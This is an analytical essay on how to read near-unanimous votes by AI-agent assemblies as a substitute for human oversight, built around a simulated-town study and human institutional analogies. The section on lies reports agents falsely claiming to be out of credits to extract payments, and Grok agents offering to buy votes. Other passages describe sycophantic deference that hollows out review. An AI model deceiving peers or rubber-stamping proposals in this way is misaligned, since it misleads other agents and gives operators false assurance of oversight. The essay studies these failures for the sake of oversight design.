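# What near-unanimous approval by AI-run deliberative bodies tells us about oversight

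## AI assemblies and three readings of a near-unanimous vote

An AI assembly is a group of language-model agents that propose measures and vote on them. Researchers have set up such assemblies in simulated towns and fisheries, and have had AI agents vote on the past ballots of real organisations. Some assemblies approve nearly everything their members propose; in one, 98% of votes were in favour. People who run AI agents need to know what such approval means, because a vote among the agents could replace checks that people no longer have time to make. The members may have agreed on the merits, they may have followed the proposer or earlier voters, or none of them may have examined the measure.

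### How an AI assembly works

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. That skill alone lets it answer questions, write code and argue a case. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful and more inclined to agree with people.

A chatbot uses the model to produce one answer to one request, while an agent uses it in a loop. Software gives the model a description of the current situation and a list of available actions. The model picks one, the software carries it out and gives the model the result, and the loop repeats.

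Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten such agents in a simulated town. Each had a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and access to more than 120 tools, which are the actions the software allows. Each also had stored memories: a log of events, a diary, and a record of its dealings with the other agents. The town made its decisions in four steps:

1. An agent submits a proposal at the town hall. An administrator, a separate AI program that takes no part in town life, checks it for clarity and duplication.
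2. Other agents read the proposal and comment on it, and its author can revise it.
3. The agents vote for or against. The proposal passes once 70% of all agents back it, and the author counts as a vote in favour automatically, so in a town of ten, six other votes are enough.
4. The administrator carries out the decision. It can amend the town's constitution, add a new tool, create an agent or remove one.

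The discussion and the vote are the only steps that address whether a measure is a good idea. The administrator does not judge merits, and the extra review for agent-written tools covers bugs, security holes and breaches of the platform's conventions.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a more mechanical version. Five agents share a fishery and write each proposed law as a short computer program. Before the vote, software tests the program on a copy of the fishery, sends faulty laws back for up to two repairs, and gives the voters a summary of the results. A simple majority enacts the law, which then runs automatically every round and can change catch limits, move money or expel a member. The trial run stops laws that break the accounting rules, but it doesn't stop valid laws that are unwise.

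Some designs don't let members vote against a proposal. In *NomicLaw* (2025), a law-making game for language models, every agent writes a rule and then votes for exactly one of the proposed rules, which may be its own. A lopsided result there shows that most agents chose the same rule, but not whether they would have rejected a bad one if they could.

Researchers have also tested AI voting on proposals from real organisations. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members vote on proposals and the rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) recounts that Capponi and colleagues had groups of AI agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight major DAOs and found that the agents' votes aligned strongly with the human outcomes. The agents' votes were not binding, since the DAOs had already decided these proposals.

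### FOR share, passage rate and unanimity

The **FOR share** is the fraction of individual votes across all proposals that are in favour. The **passage rate** is the fraction of proposals that the assembly adopts. Rehm's agents, for instance, enacted 531 of 2,171 proposals, a passage rate of 24%. **Unanimity** means that everyone who voted on a given proposal voted for it.

One assembly can have a higher FOR share than another but a lower passage rate. For example, two ten-member assemblies might each decide three proposals under a 70% threshold, with every member voting.

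| | Votes for in assembly A | Votes for in assembly B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 10 of 10 (passes) | 7 of 10 (passes) |
| Proposal 2 | 6 of 10 (fails) | 7 of 10 (passes) |
| Proposal 3 | 6 of 10 (fails) | 7 of 10 (passes) |
| FOR share | 22 of 30, or 73% | 21 of 30, or 70% |
| Passage rate | 1 of 3, or 33% | 3 of 3, or 100% |

Assembly A has the higher FOR share and rejects two proposals out of three. Assembly B adopts everything without a single unanimous vote.

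The two measures can differ less when the FOR share is close to 100%. If all ten members vote, a proposal fails only if at least four vote against it. With a FOR share of 98% over fifty proposals, ten of the 500 votes were against, so at most two proposals can have failed. The measures can differ more when members are absent. If the threshold counts all members, a proposal with six votes in favour and four members absent has a FOR share of 100% and still fails.

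Those ten opposing votes could also be distributed differently across measures. Ten measures might each have passed with one vote against, or two might each have been blocked by five. The FOR share is 98% in both cases, but the assembly blocked measures only in the second.

Reports do not always distinguish the share of votes in favor from the share of proposals that passed. Fortune (2026) gave a "98% approval rate" for 58 proposals, which a reader could easily take to mean that 98% of the proposals passed, but Akkil and colleagues had counted individual votes.

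Akkil and colleagues treat a FOR share between 55% and 85% as healthy and call anything higher the rubber-stamp band. A **rubber stamp** is a body whose approval is formally required and never in doubt. They offer the bands as an interpretation, and a run of sensible proposals would also push the share above 85%. A figure in the upper band is therefore a reason to look at how the members voted, but it doesn't by itself show that they are a rubber stamp.

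### Scrutiny and its substitutes

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines **oversight** as the ways in which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. An AI assembly's vote is not oversight in this sense, because no person takes part. It could at best serve some of the same functions, and only if the members scrutinized what they voted on.

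**Scrutiny** means examining a proposal in a way that could have led to its rejection or change. An agent that would have voted for a proposal whatever it contained has not scrutinised it, even if it wrote three thoughtful paragraphs about it.

Good debate is therefore weak evidence of scrutiny. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents scored 2.94 on a standard measure of discourse quality and human groups scored 2.98, a difference that was not statistically significant. The agents scored only 6.5 on a measure of the diversity of perspectives, while the humans scored 18.8. Someone reading the transcripts for tone and reasoning would have missed most of this gap in diversity.

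**Deference** is voting for a proposal because someone else backs it, either against one's own judgement or without having formed one. It can be reasonable, as when a member who knows nothing about energy prices follows one who does. But even then, the vote only repeats a judgement already in the count.

Several things can produce deference in a language model. **Sycophancy** is a trained tendency to agree with or please whoever the model is answering. **Conformity** is movement towards the view that most of the group has expressed. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the model sides with the user or with the majority of its peers. An assembly may have no user, in which case the model would most likely be sycophantic towards the proposer.

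Neither word applies to every friendly agreement. Under the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), agreement is sycophantic when it displaces the model's independent judgement. Warmth and genuine agreement do not count, and a model that changes its answer in light of new evidence may be updating as it should.

A model may also give way because it was unsure to begin with. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions many times to find out which answers each model gave consistently, then had a user suggest a different, wrong answer. On economics questions, the models abandoned on average 10% of the answers they had given every time and 38% of those they had wavered over. The distinction matters in assemblies too, because an agent that votes yes to please the proposer needs different training, while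 one that votes yes because it cannot evaluate the proposal needs better information or a narrower job.

### Why operators have a stake in the vote

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agents and answers for what they do. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve the agents' actions. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, conclude that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. They recommend reserving human decisions for points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and covering the rest with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. Groups of agents make the problem worse because more agents produce more activity to oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result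 oversight saturation and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every approval request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so past some point, sending more actions to a human is less safe than sending fewer.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they get from Claude Code, an AI agent for programming that can ask before it acts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so that number alone proves little. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, and people guarding their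 own files might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Even with a generous allowance for both, the approval rate was a poor guide to how much people checked.

The same arithmetic applies to an assembly. Suppose it adopts every good proposal and 98% of proposals overall. It rejected all the bad proposals if 2% of proposals were bad, but only one in ten of them if 20% were. To work out how often the assembly rejects bad proposals, an operator therefore needs an independent estimate of how many were bad, as well as the overall approval rate.

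Akkil and colleagues list self-governance as one of three possible replacements for the human reviewer, alongside software limits that make certain actions impossible and automated review by another system. They describe each as plausible, but the three together as untested over long periods. An assembly is attractive because it works at the agents' own speed, leaves a record, and appears to subject a proposal to several judgements before it takes effect.

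### Three readings of the same tally

A near-unanimous vote may show real agreement, meaning that the members weighed each proposal and found it acceptable. They might agree because they share the same aims, or because authors dropped or repaired weak drafts before the vote. If so, an operator could count the vote as a safeguard, since a bad proposal would have received less support. It would still be unclear how much ten assessments add to one when the same model makes all ten.

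The members may instead have deferred to whoever formed a view of the proposal, usually its author or the first few to vote. The operator should then treat the result as the endorsement of those few, whatever the tally, and focus on checking them. Such an assembly is also fragile, because anyone who gains control of one influential agent also gains its followers' votes.

It is also possible that no member checked the proposal. Each votes in favour because that is what members normally do, regardless of what the proposal says or who backs it. The vote then gives the operator no safeguard, and if the operator dropped another check because of the tally, the operator is worse off than with no vote at all.

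All of this can happen in one assembly. A single member might read every proposal closely while nine follow its vote, so the operator appears to have ten checks but has only one. Members might also examine some kinds of proposal and approve others without scrutiny, as human reviewers do. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. An assembly with similar habits might be a fair check on proposals to remove a member but no check on routine spending, and a FOR share pooled over both would hide the difference.

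## The assembly that voted 98% in favour

The 98% figure comes from a study published in May 2026 by Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI agents for businesses. Akkil and colleagues at the company ran five copies of their simulated town for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. The agents had the same roles, tools, rules and starting money in every town, and only the language models behind them differed. Four towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four, with two agents each on Claude and GPT-5-mini and three each on Gemini and Grok.

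The towns had no overall goal, but the agents had to keep themselves alive. Their energy fell constantly, recharging it cost ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but nothing enforced them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, who later rebuilt the town from the published material, note in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) that an agent could report a crime but the report had no effect.

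### Five towns, five voting records

The Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. No other town came close to that share. In the table below, the crime and survivor figures come from Akkil and colleagues' blog post announcing the study, and the new constitutional articles come from their paper. The other towns' proposal counts come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*, and their shares of FOR votes come from the technology site KOCPC.

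| Town | Proposals | FOR share | New constitutional articles | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 98% | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26 | 73% | 12 | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 59 | 63% | 15 | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 80% | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | no votes cast | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Grok agents all died within four days and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven, so their voting records are short or empty. Only the Gemini and mixed towns are of much use for comparison with Claude's town.

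The blog post and the paper describe the mixed town differently. In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues place it within their healthy range of 55% to 85% and say it shows the strongest evidence of substantive debate. In the paper, they place it near 55%, the threshold below which they describe gridlock, and suggest that its agents could not agree on shared priorities. A share of 63% fits the blog post better. The crime counts also differ, at 352 in the blog post and 237 in the paper.

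Deaths also make the mixed town's votes hard to compare with the others. If the 70% threshold applied to living agents, the last three survivors could pass a proposal only if all of them voted for it, because two out of three is 67%.

### Rules and instructions that shaped the vote

The first article of the town's constitution sets the 70% threshold and gives a proposal's author an automatic vote in favour. The threshold counts all agents, and a proposal fails once it can no longer reach it. In a full town of ten, voting therefore ends when six of the other nine agents have voted in favour or four have voted against. Elsewhere in the paper, Akkil and colleagues say that only the agents present at the town hall vote. Their account of the Claude town fits the constitution's version, since the early measures they list each passed with six votes.

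Agents can vote only at the town hall, so one that dislikes a proposal can stay away. Its absence hurts the proposal as much as a vote against it would, but doesn't lower the FOR share.

The administrator program also affects the share, because it can hold back a muddled or repetitive draft that some agents might have voted against.

Several instructions should have made the agents more critical. The prompt told every agent to weigh the pros and cons of each proposal and not to "simply vote 'for' everything" or simply follow others. The constitution required independent judgement in voting and treated silence as a breach of civic duty.

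The role of one agent, Anchor, was largely to disagree. Its title was conflict mediator, but its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict" and to force the issue whenever the others agreed too easily. Another agent, Lovely, was to ask whether the town should make a change when others were rushing into it.

Other instructions favoured passing laws. A prompt section headed "bias toward action" warned that agents would lose energy and influence through empty talk and passive observation. Spark, the innovation leader, was to aim for the highest rate of proposals in the city. Flora, the resource strategist, was to push for taxes, bounties and penalties, and to lobby other agents in person before votes.

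Influence was one of four needs that the prompt displayed as a percentage. Agents could raise it by getting proposals accepted, writing blog posts, or making physical contact, which ranged from hugs to punches. They therefore had a reason to write proposals that would pass, but no direct reason to approve each other's, although two agents might have traded support. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found in the town's logs that Influence had no effect on anything, so any motivation to raise it must have come from the wording of the prompt.

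The instructions to be critical had little visible effect in the Claude town. The ten agents together cast at most eight opposing votes in 15 days. Even if Anchor cast all of them, it would have opposed fewer than one proposal in seven.

### How many proposals passed

Akkil and colleagues report the number of proposals and votes in the Claude town and the share of votes in favour, but not the share of proposals that passed. The calculations here are inferences from those figures. They assume that the 332 votes exclude proposers' automatic votes and that voting on each proposal stopped at the sixth vote in favour.

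98% means about 325 votes for and 7 against. Because the percentage is rounded, the number against could be from 5 to 8.

Each proposal needed six votes to pass, so the 325 votes in favour could pass at most 54 of the 58 proposals, or 93%. If the 332 votes include the proposers' automatic votes, each proposal that passed used seven of the 325, and the maximum falls to 46.

The passage rate also has a lower limit, because a proposal that failed can have had at most five votes in favour. If 35 proposals passed with six votes each and the other 23 got five each, the total is exactly 325. If fewer than 35 had passed, the total would be lower. The passage rate was therefore between 60% and 93%.

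It was probably near the top of that range, because it would be a strange coincidence for twenty-three proposals all to fall one vote short. Akkil and colleagues also report that by the second day every proposal submitted had passed, and that the town kept up this pace for the whole run.

Eight opposing votes can have been cast against at most eight proposals, so at least 50 of the 58 drew no recorded opposition. Defeating a proposal took four opposing votes, so the agents voted down at most two, or at most one if there were only seven opposing votes. Yet at least four proposals did not pass. Some of these must have failed another way. The administrator may have held them back, their proposers may have dropped them, or too few agents may have voted. If the agents did block proposals, they did so mostly by not voting.

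Some press reports misread the 98%. Gizmodo wrote that the Claude town passed 98% of its proposals. That would be 57 proposals, which would require 342 votes in favour, ten more than the town cast in total. Angelo (2026), in Fortune's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, described all 332 votes as votes in favour, which would make the share 100%.

The other towns' figures are also shares of votes, though Gizmodo treated them as shares of proposals. In these towns the arithmetic is consistent with Gizmodo's reading. For example, a 27% rejection rate on 26 proposals would mean that seven were rejected.

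Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that Emergence AI has released logs of every action the agents took in all five towns, but not the software that ran them. Anyone who wants exact numbers can look for them in those logs.

### Whether early closing hid opposition

Voting in the Claude town usually stopped with three of the nine agents still to vote. Across 58 proposals, the agents cast 332 of 522 possible votes. More than a third of the possible votes are missing, and some might have been against.

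To estimate how much opposition the closing rule could hide, suppose that one of the nine voters opposes every proposal, the other eight support every proposal, and they vote in random order. Voting ends at the sixth vote in favour, so the opponent's vote is recorded only if it is among the first six cast, which happens two times in three. Over nine proposals, the record will on average contain 54 votes for and 6 against, a FOR share of 90%.

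The same calculation works for two or three opponents. If the order is random, the recorded share matches the true support among all ten agents, including the author.

| Opponents per proposal | Support among all ten agents | Recorded FOR share, random order | Recorded FOR share, opponents vote last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Early closing alone does not produce a 98% share in favour. A single agent that opposed everything and voted at random times would have cast about 36 opposing votes before voting closed on 54 successful proposals. The Claude town had about seven, as expected with roughly one opponent for every five proposals.

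The last column shows the exception. If opponents tend to vote late, the rule can leave up to three of them out of the count on every proposal. They might vote late because an agent that reads a measure closely and comments on it first will get to the vote later than one that approves it on sight. An author can also line up six supporters before submitting anything, as Flora's instructions to lobby in person encouraged. Stopping the count at six therefore favours quick approval over slow examination.

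The vote times in the logs would show whether the few opposing votes came late, and the diaries and conversations of the agents who never voted might show what they thought. An operator can avoid the problem by keeping the vote open until everyone has voted or a deadline has passed, even if the outcome is already certain.

### The 55–85% band and two descriptions of one town

Akkil and colleagues justify their healthy band on the grounds that it leaves enough agreement to pass proposals and enough dissent to suggest real deliberation. They set its limits without offering data from human legislatures or other AI assemblies.

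The table above applies the upper limit to a town of ten. If one member objects to every measure, the FOR share is 90% and the assembly counts as a rubber stamp. If a second member does the same, the share falls to 80% and the assembly counts as healthy, even if the other eight approve every proposal without reading it.

The lower part of the band is also a problem, because an assembly that splits six to four in favour of every proposal has a FOR share of 60%, which counts as healthy, but would never pass anything under a 70% threshold.

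Being inside the band didn't mean that a town did well, either. The Gemini town was inside it and recorded 683 crimes. The mixed town, at 63%, was also inside it and lost seven of its ten agents. The Claude town, the only one without a crime, was far outside it. An operator should therefore not take a share of 70% as a sign that a group of agents is governing itself well. These results don't show that near-unanimous voting prevented crime, though, since agents could attack or rob each other whatever the town had voted for.

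Akkil and colleagues describe the Claude town differently in their blog post and their paper. In the blog post, they see a "rubber-stamp dynamic" in which participation stayed high but meaningful dissent was largely absent. In the paper, they also place the town in the rubber-stamp band, but add that the volume of votes suggests "active rather than nominal engagement". They label the town's system of government "stable deliberative governance".

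The number of votes is weak evidence of engagement. Passing all 58 proposals would have taken 348 votes, and the town cast 332. Ten agents that approved nearly everything without reading it would have cast about as many. The number of proposals shows only that their authors were busy.

The word "deliberative" doesn't add much either. Akkil and colleagues gave that label to towns where proposals and votes continued throughout, the population survived, crimes stayed near zero and the rules visibly grew. None of these criteria requires anyone to have examined a proposal or changed their mind about it.

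The content of the proposals gives some reason to doubt that everyone would have agreed after careful thought. On the first day, the Claude town passed twelve measures, including ones that set up trust scores, a credit exchange and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Another was an "inaction tax", which took credits from stagnant agents and gave them to others. Agents in this town use credits to buy the energy that keeps them alive, so some resistance to the tax would have been natural.

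On the other hand, the constitution that all ten agents started with already called stagnation a breach of the social contract. Agents that accepted this and thought of themselves as hard-working could sincerely support the tax. They were also copies of one model, so they were more likely to reason alike.

Logs of what the agents did before they voted would be better evidence. If most voters read the proposals and authors often changed their drafts in response to comments, that would support the paper's description. The logs would support the blog post's description if agents regularly voted within moments of arriving at the town hall, without opening the proposal.

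### Lies in a town without crime

The Claude town had no recorded punches, thefts or fires, but it had more confirmed deceptions than any other town. Akkil and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search all 70,489 logged actions in the five towns for possible deception, then checked the flagged actions against the records of payments, votes and other events.

The Claude town had 18 confirmed deceptions, against 12 in the mixed town, five in the Gemini town and four in the Grok town. In nearly all the Claude cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, and asked each of them for a credit. The payment records showed that it still had credits.

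The model flagged another 11 actions in the Claude town, all from two experiments in which agents agreed to spread claims they knew to be false to see how the others would respond. Akkil and colleagues left these actions out of the count because it is debatable whether a declared experiment is a violation.

The count of 18 overstates the problem, because a plea sent to five agents counts as five deceptions. All 29 flagged actions came from about six episodes. The Grok town also had only four days to produce any.

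These lies were about money, and there is no evidence that they misled anyone about a proposal. They still matter to an operator considering relying on the vote, because they show that the agents were willing to mislead each other when they stood to gain. A member that supports a proposal on its author's word is therefore taking a risk. The prompt also listed a rough credit level for every resident, so the recipients of a plea could at least partly check it. Members that don't make such easy checks are unlikely to make harder ones on a draft law.

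The same audit makes it unlikely that vote-buying explains the 98%. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns, one in the Grok town and one in the mixed town, where the recipient returned the money. They found none in the Claude town, though their search will have missed some cases because it looked at 50 actions at a time and cut long entries short.

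### How far the result reaches

All the figures come from a single run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that each town's general character stayed the same but the numbers varied. They don't give the range, so it is unclear whether 98% was typical for the Claude town or unusually high. They describe their findings as illustrations and make no statistical claims about which model is better.

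Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that studies like this need several runs of each condition to separate real patterns from chance, and their own study had 79 main runs. They asked Emergence AI for the original software but had received no answer by the time they finished, so they built their own version. It used only Grok models, because the Grok town had been the most violent, so their work doesn't test whether a town of Claude agents would approve nearly everything again.

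The choice of models also limits what we can conclude from the vote. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models over each company's best because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. A stronger model might notice more flaws in proposals and vote against them more often. It might also write better proposals, in which case the FOR share could stay at 98% because the proposals deserved approval.

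All the towns also had the same ten roles, so the study cannot separate the effect of the model from its interaction with those roles. A town running the same model might have voted differently with three agents like Anchor, or with none like Spark.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It recommends formally verified safety systems, meaning limits on agents that are mathematically proven to hold, and Gizmodo pointed out that it sells such systems. This is a reason to be careful with labels such as "healthy" and "rubber stamp", which depend on judgement, but not to doubt the vote counts, especially as the company has released its logs.

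A second season could answer some of these questions. Akkil and colleagues announced on the project's page that it would include new towns running on Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4, along with another mixed town. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

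## The case that the agreement is real

The simplest explanation for a vote like the Claude town's 98% is that the members liked the proposals. Members of an AI assembly often run on the same model, so they bring the same knowledge and much the same values to every proposal. They also live under the same constitution and face the same problems. If one agent concludes that a measure is a good idea, the others may well reach that conclusion independently.

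Many proposals are also easy to support. A rule that public research claims must be testable places little burden on the members and may help them, so an agent could study it for an hour and still vote for it.

Sharing a model is not enough to produce near-unanimity. All ten agents in the Gemini town also ran on one model, and only 73% of their votes were in favour. A defender of the Claude town's record therefore has to consider the proposals as well as the voters, and the most plausible explanation is that agents submitted only what they expected to pass.

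### Authors who propose only what will pass

People who need someone's approval work out in advance what that person will accept, and adjust their plans to fit. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and his *Man and His Government* (1963) has a chapter on it. For example, a minister who knows that parliament would reject a new tax doesn't propose it. Parliament has changed government policy without holding a vote, and someone who looked only at its votes would miss that influence.

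An assembly can pass a much larger share of its proposals if members predict how the vote will go before submitting them. Suppose the members have 100 ideas for laws and, after careful thought, would reject 30 of them. If they submit all 100, the passage rate is 70%. Now suppose that each member predicts the result for its own ideas, is right nine times in ten, and submits only those it expects to pass. The members hold back 27 of the 30 unpopular ideas and, by mistake, 7 of the 70 popular ones. The assembly then passes 63 of the 66 proposals submitted, or 95%, even though the voters apply the same standards as before.

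In *Political Prowess or "Lady Luck"?* (2009), the political scientist Sebastian Saiegh collected the success rates of presidents and prime ministers in 39 countries between 1946 and 2000. A leader who knew exactly how every legislator would vote could adjust or drop any bill that was going to fail, so the passage rate would always be 100%. In practice, leaders got 74.2% of their bills through the lower house on average. The rate was below 10% in Brazil in 1954–55 and 100% in Canada in 1955 and Ireland in 1991.

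Saiegh attributes the defeats to bad predictions. Legislators answer to their voters, their party leaders and their own convictions, and when these conflict, a leader proposing a bill can't be sure how they will vote. A success rate therefore depends on what leaders propose and how well they predict votes, as well as on how much legislators like their policies. Saiegh found higher rates in most parliamentary systems, where leaders have more reason to be careful because losing a vote can bring down the government.

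AI agents that share a model should be easier to predict than legislators. They have no voters or parties to answer to, and an agent drafting a proposal can predict the others' objections by asking itself what it would object to. On Saiegh's account, such a group should pass close to 100% of its proposals, even if every member were ready to vote no.

The evidence from legislatures also suggests some caution. Saiegh found that leaders whose party held about 5% of the seats passed 51% of their bills, against 90% for those with about 70%. If leaders could anticipate votes perfectly, their party's share of the seats wouldn't affect their success, because weak leaders would propose less ambitious bills, so leaders evidently adjust only in part. In a later handbook chapter, *LawMaking*, Saiegh adds that success also depends on whether leaders have the means to buy votes.

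Saiegh also simulated legislators who decided every vote by tossing a coin. When the leader's party held 45% of the seats, a majority of its members ended up on the winning side 74.1% of the time. Real leaders with that share of seats passed about 75% of their bills. Saiegh does not believe that legislators toss coins, but the match shows that very different ways of voting can produce about the same passage rate.

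Anticipation also works as a check only if the members would vote against a bad proposal. An author who expects the members to approve anything will submit proposals just as confidently, and all of the proposals will pass. Friedrich's rule can explain why a careful assembly almost never votes no, but a record without rejections doesn't show that the assembly was careful.

### Ministers and directors who rarely vote no

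Several respected human institutions have voting records much like the Claude town's. In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the member states vote on EU laws. Most laws need only a qualified majority (55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population), but the ministers try to reach consensus, and often nobody votes against. By the time they vote, officials and ambassadors have usually spent months negotiating the text, and the country chairing the meetings tends to delay the vote until it expects the law to pass.

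A government that dislikes a clause fights it during the negotiations before the vote. If it loses, it may still vote for the law, because a vote against would change nothing and could annoy governments whose help it will need later. A unanimous vote in the Council can therefore include states that would have preferred a different law, but those states usually had a real chance to change it beforehand.

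Company boards vote no even less often. In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) studied how directors behave in private, using detailed minutes of board and committee meetings. The minutes came from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake, they explain in a post on the study. They covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, according to a summary by NBER, an American economic research organisation.

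The directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3% of issues, and on 99% of issues they were given only one option. But they asked for more information on 8% of issues and took the initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's position. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that the boards were active monitors.

That conclusion depends partly on counting by meeting rather than by issue. The three kinds of activity affected at most about 19% of issues, even if they never overlapped, so the boards let at least four in five go through without any of them. Many of those issues were probably routine. The minutes also can't show which proposals the chief executive left out because the board would have objected, and companies part-owned by a government may not be typical. Still, counting only the votes would have missed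 most of what the directors did.

### A court that almost never refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may monitor suspected spies, terrorists and other agents of foreign powers. In 2013 the government made 1,655 applications. The court rejected none and modified 34, according to the Benton Institute's *Surveillance orders declined in 2013*. It had last rejected one in 2009, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

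Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, responded in two letters to senators, the later of them the *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. Walton explained that most of the court's work takes place before the government formally applies:

1. The government normally sends a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision.
2. One of the court's lawyers checks the draft against the law, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that covers any weaknesses.
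3. The judge forms a preliminary view. The judge may be ready to approve, or may want more facts, extra conditions, a shorter period of surveillance or a hearing.
4. The court's lawyer tells the government, which can revise the application, ask for a hearing, submit it unchanged or drop it.
5. The government files a final version, and the judge rules on it.

The official statistics count only final versions of applications, so if the government drops a draft after learning that a judge intends to refuse it, the refusal never appears. Friedrich's rule applies here with less guesswork, because the judge tells the government what the reaction will be.

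Walton's staff had begun to count the changes, and found that 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September 2013 ended with substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. The count covered changes to the information the government provided or the powers the court granted, and excluded corrections of typing errors. The 34 modifications in the official record come to about 2% of that year's applications. The two figures cover different periods and don't count quite the same things, but the gap suggests that most of the court's influence was missing from the official record.

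Walton also compared the court with the judges who approve wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases. Between 2008 and 2012, those judges turned down five of 13,593 requests. Prosecutors know what the law requires and can prepare their requests to meet it. The comparison would not reassure anyone who thinks those judges are also too lenient.

The critics had good answers. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology news site, that the 24.4% was "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court's objections involved. Walton's definition covers both a request for one more paragraph of background and a refusal to let the government monitor someone's phone. Adding facts can make an application more accurate, but it does not by itself reduce the surveillance. Walton acknowledged that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, can be a judgement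 call.

Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that the same letters could support a charge that the court worked "hand in glove" with the government's lawyers. Walton had written that court staff might meet the lawyers as often as two or three times a week, or once or twice a month in quiet periods. Frequent contact lets a court fix problems early, but it can also lead staff to see the applications from the government's side, especially since usually nobody is present to argue against them.

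Close examination did not always protect the public. Walton wrote that the court's lawyers and judges spent more time than usual on applications to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The court repeatedly approved the programme, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise it.

The court's record therefore shows that a body can approve everything and still ask questions that lead to changes. It doesn't show that this scrutiny was strict enough. The lesson for the operator of an AI assembly is to keep the drafts and the comments on them, because Walton's staff could not have answered the critics if they had kept only the final rulings.

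### A citizens' assembly that rejected more

People who deliberate don't always filter their ideas so thoroughly before voting. In 2026 Snohomish County, in Washington state, brought together 40 randomly selected residents to discuss how the local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that over three weekends they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, or at most 69%.

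The residents reached strong consensus on the recommendations they adopted, even though they left many proposals out. Broad agreement among its members therefore doesn't by itself justify an assembly's record of approving everything.

But the lower rate does not mean the residents were stricter than the surveillance court's judges. In the earlier example, the same voters passed 70% of proposals when authors submitted everything and 95% when authors held back the ideas they expected to fail. Government lawyers have good reason not to file applications they expect to lose, whereas a citizens' assembly has good reason to put many ideas to a vote, because its purpose is to find out which ones people support.

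### AI debaters who converged without simply giving in

*Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025, *EPJ Data Science*) reports an experiment in which groups of AI agents consistently converged towards agreement. The agents seem to have agreed "not through sycophancy or blind conformity" but because they found some opinions more persuasive than others.

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, a manuscript of the study by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, describes groups of 140 agents running on one of two small models, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. The groups debated the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. The researchers chose it because it has no accepted answer that the models could have learned. Some groups debated the claim that the ship was the same, and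 others debated the claim that it was different.

Each agent began with an assigned opinion from 0 (strong disagreement with the claim) to 6 (strong agreement). The debate lasted 30 rounds, with 140 random pairings in each. In every pair, one agent argued for its opinion and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. Accepting it moved the listener's opinion one step closer to the speaker's, and rejecting it moved the opinion one step further away. The researchers ran each version ten times.

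When opinions were evenly spread at the start, the Mistral groups came to agree with whichever claim they were debating. The Llama groups came to agree that the ship was the same, but most of their agents ended up mildly disagreeing with the claim that it was different.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers looked at which opinions the agents accepted. A purely sycophantic agent would accept favourable and unfavourable opinions equally often. Mistral agents accepted their partner's opinion more than 60% of the time when it was more favourable to the claim than their own, but as little as 20% of the time when it was less favourable. Llama agents showed the same tendency more weakly. This is good evidence that the agents weren't agreeing with every partner.

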